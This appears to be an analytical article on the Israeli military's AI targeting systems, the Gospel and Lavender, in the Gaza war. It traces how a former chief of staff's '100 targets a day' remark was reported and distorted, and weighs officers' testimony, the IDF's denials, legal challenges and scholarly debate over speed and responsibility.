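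The same sources suggest that the army could also have reached 15,000 by widening its definition of a target, without anyone skipping vetting. A security official said that in earlier operations the IDF did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing, and that he understood it could now mark the home of any military operative. The magazine cites an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members, so this change alone could have added thousands of buildings. Another former official said that Hamas has something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do so. An analyst could carefully confirm such a building's link to Hamas and approve it within the rules at the time. This explanation seems at least as good as Raz's, and the two are compatible.

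The IDF denies that its standards fell. In its statement of 2 November 2023, it said that the Gospel helped it produce targets for precise attacks that badly hurt Hamas and did very little harm to bystanders. According to Brumfiel, the statement describes a system that gives recommendations to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. The later statement adds that these tools reduce errors by showing the analyst more of the relevant intelligence. Mimran and Dahan likewise call the software's output a "very preliminary" part of the process.

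In its first analysis, RUSI accepts that the legal checks were rigorous. It argues that the army knew roughly how many people each strike would kill, because Israel watches Gaza so closely and its lawyers sign off on every target, and that the civilian deaths therefore followed from deliberate decisions. On this view, Raz is wrong about the vetting, and better vetting would not have saved many lives. *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, is more sympathetic to Israel, which it describes as acting in self-defence. It appeared while the IDF was massing for a possible ground invasion, too early to take account of the 15,000 strikes or the testimony about the directorate.

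The IDF has written procedures and has said on the record what analysts are supposed to do, but it has not published how long they spend on a target or how often an audit finds a mistake. The critics have first-hand accounts of what analysts did, but these come from a handful of anonymous people, some of whom had left before the war. Mimran, who defends the process, told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure will be more likely to accept the machine's recommendations whether or not they are correct.

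The most useful missing number is the share of the Gospel's proposed targets that analysts rejected. If they rejected half, their review was clearly filtering the proposals, but if they rejected one in a hundred, either the system was extraordinarily accurate or the review was a formality. Even the IDF may be unable to calculate this share for the May 2021 operation Kochavi was describing, because it had not been collecting the targets its analysts discarded.

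## How the remarks were used in reporting on the Gospel and Lavender

On 30 November 2023, nearly eight weeks into the Gaza war, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the investigation that made Kochavi's remark widely known. The editors adapted his words for a subheading, "The machine produced 100 targets in one day". The text below it tried to explain why the air force, which had run out of worthwhile targets in both 2014 and 2021, had not run out again despite much heavier bombing.

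The magazine's main answer was the Gospel, a system that intelligence sources said recommended the homes of junior Hamas members as targets. Junior members far outnumber senior officials. The magazine then quoted Kochavi, the army's former commander, to show that the army had created a unit for this purpose in 2019 and that he thought it had worked.

Kochavi's words are good evidence that the army had such a unit, but they do not explain the supply of targets in 2023. At 100 targets a day, the directorate would have fallen far behind the roughly 430 strikes a day that the IDF was reporting. The magazine also does not explain why the air force ran out of targets in 2021, during the operation Kochavi was describing. The magazine had a more relevant statement from the senior officer in charge of the target bank, who told The Jerusalem Post in 2023 that the army could now generate targets faster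 than it attacked them. Its quotation of Kochavi also leaves out the clause saying that the IDF attacked only half of the new targets. That clause would have helped the magazine's case, because it implies that some targets were left over.

The quotation comes shortly after several paragraphs on the Gospel. The magazine never writes that Kochavi was talking about that system, but a reader could easily think so.

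The Guardian reported the remark the next day in Ynet's wording, including the clause about half the targets. The American law and policy site Just Security quoted the passage in full as evidence that Israel had used AI in war before 2023. The remark supports that conclusion well, because Kochavi had commanded the operation and was speaking on the record.

### How the figures changed in retelling

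A week later, an Australian researcher, Bianca Baggiarini, wrote about the investigation for The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics. The headline, *Israel’s AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza*, turned a statement about 2021 into one about the present. In the text, Baggiarini cites a former head of the IDF as saying that human analysts might produce 50 targets a year, while the Gospel can produce 100 a day, with real-time recommendations on which to attack. Kochavi had credited a directorate of several hundred people, many of whom were presumably analysts themselves, and had not mentioned real-time recommendations. The article attributed that detail to him, but it came from one of +972 Magazine's anonymous sources.

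Baggiarini wrote about how faster decisions leave less room for ethical judgement, and her argument does not depend on the exact number. But the headline spread further than the argument. An Indian newspaper site ran PTI's *Israel’s AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza* (2023) on 10 December. A copy dated 16 December appears in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence FOI 725 23 24 Document* (2024), a list of articles with a predicted "defence relevancy" score for each, where it scored 98.6%.

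Other writers made different mistakes. On 13 December The New Arab wrote that older systems could produce "50 targets in a day" and the Gospel 100. If both figures are daily rates, this turns a 730-fold increase into a doubling. Kozlovski wrote in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* (May 2024) that the Gospel had reportedly enabled the IDF to produce 100 new targets a day for its "ongoing campaign". This applied the figure to the new war, for which it was too low, because the IDF's own statements in November 2023 implied at least 150 a day.

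The American blog Informed Comment (2024) published the most misleading version in April 2024. It credits both figures to "intelligence officers" who explained how the Gospel had helped them. But the wording closely follows +972 Magazine's translation of Kochavi, so the only source was probably still Kochavi, who had a reform to defend. A reader who had already seen his interview would take the blog's version as confirmation from several people inside the system.

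### The Lavender investigation

On 3 April 2024, the two Israeli outlets published a second investigation, about a system previously unknown to the public. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI to generate targets for assassination. They said that Lavender marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, including the lowest ranks, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. At its peak, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people.

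According to the officers, the army gave sweeping approval to use these lists without requiring anyone to check why the machine had listed a person or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. At that speed, ten officers working 12-hour days could review all 37,000 names in under two days, compared with about ten months at an hour per name.

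The officers also said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to an armed group, and others had none. According to Informed Comment, the figure comes from early in the war, when the IDF manually checked several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90% were correct. Applied to the whole list, a 10% error rate means 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample was random and contained 300 names, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000 through chance alone. The rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant, and the army has not published their criteria.

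The error rate covers only the person on the list. The officers said the army usually attacked these people at home, often at night with their families present, because they were easiest to find there. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked them and showed when they had gone home. The officers told the magazine and The Guardian, which had access to their testimony, that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant at some points, and as few as five at others. Under those rules, even a list with no errors would have led to many civilian deaths.

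Abraham traces the idea to *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by an author writing as "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom he identifies as the commander of Unit 8200. The author wanted a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets during a war and remove what he called a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them. The book came out in the year of Guardian of the Walls, but it is not evidence that the army already had such a machine.

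Within a day, the Fortune article *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain* (Meyer, 2024) raised the possibility that AI accounted for thousands of civilian deaths. The officers had said much the same, but they had also described the strikes on homes and the permitted number of deaths, both of which commanders decided.

### The IDF's reply

The IDF told The Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to the Florida news site FlaglerLive. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Schrader (2024) reported in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* that on 7 April a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended its use. In its longer statement that June, the IDF said that Lavender organises information about members of armed groups in Gaza,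 that it is not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack, and that analysts may not treat people as targets just because they appear in it.

The IDF's denial depends largely on the word "identifies". Under the IDF's rules, only a human analyst can identify a target, so by definition no software does. The denial could therefore be accurate even if an algorithm ranked people and passed the highest-scoring ones to an analyst. *Expedient or Reckless?*, the Opinio Juris article, argues that the IDF and its critics agree on key points, including what the tools do. Based on the IDF's technical description, the article describes Lavender as a store of intelligence that displays persons of interest as a layer, perhaps on a map or a diagram of contacts. The machine appears to fill that layer without active human involvement, and if so, calling Lavender a database does not explain how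 people are added to it.

The two sides contradict each other about what officers had to do next. The IDF says officers must assess each person independently, while the officers say the army told them they need not. Both could be right, because the officers were talking about the first weeks of the war and the IDF statement describes the regulations "in force" when it was published. The IDF has not said whether it relaxed the rules in October 2023. It rejects the whole account of unlawful, machine-led targeting as "completely false", but the testimony of six people with direct experience is substantial evidence, even if they are anonymous and one journalist selected what to quote.

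### What the figure of 100 a day can say about Lavender

Goodfriend (2024), in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, and the IDF both distinguish the Gospel, which proposes sites, from Lavender, which reportedly scores people. The two systems can still lead to the same strike, since a militant's home can also be proposed as a site.

Kochavi did not say how many of his 100 targets were people, so his figure is at most indirect evidence about Lavender. It shows that the army wanted many more targets and had reorganised to get them. The difference in scale also suggests that he was counting something other than Lavender's output. At 100 a day, the directorate would have needed just over a year to produce 37,000 targets, whereas a program that scores a whole population can produce a list of that length as soon as someone sets the cut-off score.

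Col. Yoav's talk of February 2023 is much more relevant to Lavender, and The Guardian drew attention to it again in April 2024, after the Lavender investigation came out. Israel Defense reported that he described "a system that knows how to locate dangerous people". According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that these methods had helped the IDF target at least two Hamas commanders in May 2021, one from a missile squad and one from an anti-tank unit. The tool compared people with known militants and ranked the results, as the officers say Lavender does. The talk is difficult to reconcile with the IDF's later statement that it uses no AI to identify terrorists, unless the IDF meant "identify" in the narrow sense used in its rules.

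But the reports of the talk do not say the tool was Lavender. The colonel spoke of 200 new targets, and Lavender's list was 185 times as long. If the army used the same tool in both wars, it must have lowered the threshold, broadened its definition of a militant or greatly expanded the data. The officers' account suggests it broadened the definition, because the army had previously reserved attacks on family homes mainly for senior figures.

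Israel Defense also reports that the unit updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 operation, or roughly 14 times a day. This is evidence against RUSI's doubt that the IDF corrects its models while they are in use, at least for this tool. However, an "update" could be anything from retraining a model to adding a name.

### Requests for an investigation

The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) wrote to the military's chief lawyer on 10 December 2023, ten days after the first investigation, and filed a freedom of information request the same day. ACRI asked for an urgent review of whether the Gospel complied with Israeli and international law and whether biases in the system could lead the army to attack the wrong people. The Jerusalem Post described the request as a typical first step towards a petition to the High Court.

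ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System* summarises the replies. In February 2024 the army said that the Gospel shows the analyst the information behind each recommendation, that the analyst examines the intelligence independently, and that at least one other party separately reviews and approves the decision. This reply addresses ACRI's worry that nobody could see inside the system, but it doesn't include how long the examination takes or how often it leads to a rejection. The military's lawyers then said that the use of the Gospel was "fully consistent" with the army's legal obligations. ACRI was not satisfied, and on 17 April it joined the Akevot Institute, an Israeli research organisation, in asking the Attorney General for an independent external investigation.

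ACRI refers in general terms to army publications and journalism, and its summary does not mention Kochavi. ACRI did not need his figure because the army had already confirmed using the Gospel.

Human Rights Watch had a different kind of evidence: data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake, and that the organisation found in May 2024. It included what looked like operational data from a system for monitoring the evacuation of Gaza. Human Rights Watch argued that locating phones through cell towers was a poor way to estimate how many civilians were in an area, especially after power cuts and damage to the telephone network. A commander might wrongly conclude that an area was almost empty and attack it. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, a press release from that September, adds that the army had not answered detailed questions sent on 13 May. This criticism is much more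 specific than any that could be based on a daily total, because it identifies an input and explains how it could fail.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply troubled by the news reports about AI in Gaza. Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, said that if the reports were true, many Israeli strikes would be disproportionate attacks and therefore war crimes.

The Washington Post added its own sources in December 2024. In the version that the NZ Herald republished, two people familiar with the operation say that the Gospel refilled the target bank quickly enough for the bombing to continue without interruption. This supports +972 Magazine's 2023 explanation far more directly than Kochavi's remark did, because it concerns the war that +972 was reporting on. The Post also describes a decade-long effort to put AI at the centre of Israeli intelligence, which would mean the work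 began about five years before the Targets Directorate. Kochavi's account of a unit that transformed target production leaves out that earlier work.

The Jerusalem Post reported that the investigation had also revealed a debate among senior officers about the quality of the intelligence. The Washington Post had written that some experts considered Israel's AI programs the most advanced military AI initiative ever deployed. The Jerusalem Post's summary wrongly applied that description to the target bank, which is a list and not an AI program. Retellings of Kochavi's remarks contain similar errors.

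### From speed to responsibility

Academic writers have focused more on who is responsible for a strike than on how many targets the army can produce. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask whether programmers, procurement officers, operators or commanders are criminally responsible when AI leads people to make a targeting mistake. They argue that UN expert groups have concentrated too narrowly on banning fully autonomous weapons, while the Gospel and Lavender only advise people. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, examines the same kind of system together with facial recognition. These legal questions depend little on whether the directorate produced 20 targets a day or 100.

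The number matters more to writers who think speed itself changed the war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, builds on +972 Magazine's first investigation in an essay on the "algorithmic intensification" of military killing. Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that automated target recognition helps exonerate governments that choose to fight endless wars. The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy also treats AI as a source of legitimacy in a 2026 essay. On this view, an army benefits from using a machine even if the machine adds few good targets, because its output makes a political choice look technical.

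By 2026 campaigners were citing larger figures. CounterVortex's *Civil society call to end AI in warfare* reports on a coalition that cited Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza, as well as American strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of a campaign against Iran. That is about 1,000 a day, ten times Kochavi's figure, but his figure is for new targets rather than targets struck, so the difference does not show that AI was producing targets ten times faster.

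On 30 November 2026, three years to the day after the first investigation, +972 Magazine published Ben Daniel's essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). It opens with Netanyahu's reported demand for 5,000 targets and notes that the shortage of targets had disappeared a month later. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start, and that AI made this possible by producing targets fast enough and by making the bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions that lawyers could defend. He cites about 193,000 buildings damaged or destroyed by July 2025, 78% of all structures in Gaza, and more than 72,000 recorded deaths by February 2026.

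His claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI is hard to prove. The air force struck 100 to 190 targets a day in earlier wars without the directorate. Netanyahu reportedly replied to Halevi that the army should bomb without targets, which would not have required AI to find any. The damage figures also do not separate air strikes from shelling and demolition on the ground.

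Ben Daniel's argument about legal cover is stronger. If the army would bomb only what its officers had approved, it needed a file for every building, and software that produced files quickly would remove a constraint. He adds that the laws of war examine attacks one at a time, so each strike can be judged lawful while the total becomes enormous. He also argues that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, more people who were not the intended targets died, because accuracy became a reason to use force more often. A directorate that generates 100 targets a day could have the same effect, even if every target is correct.
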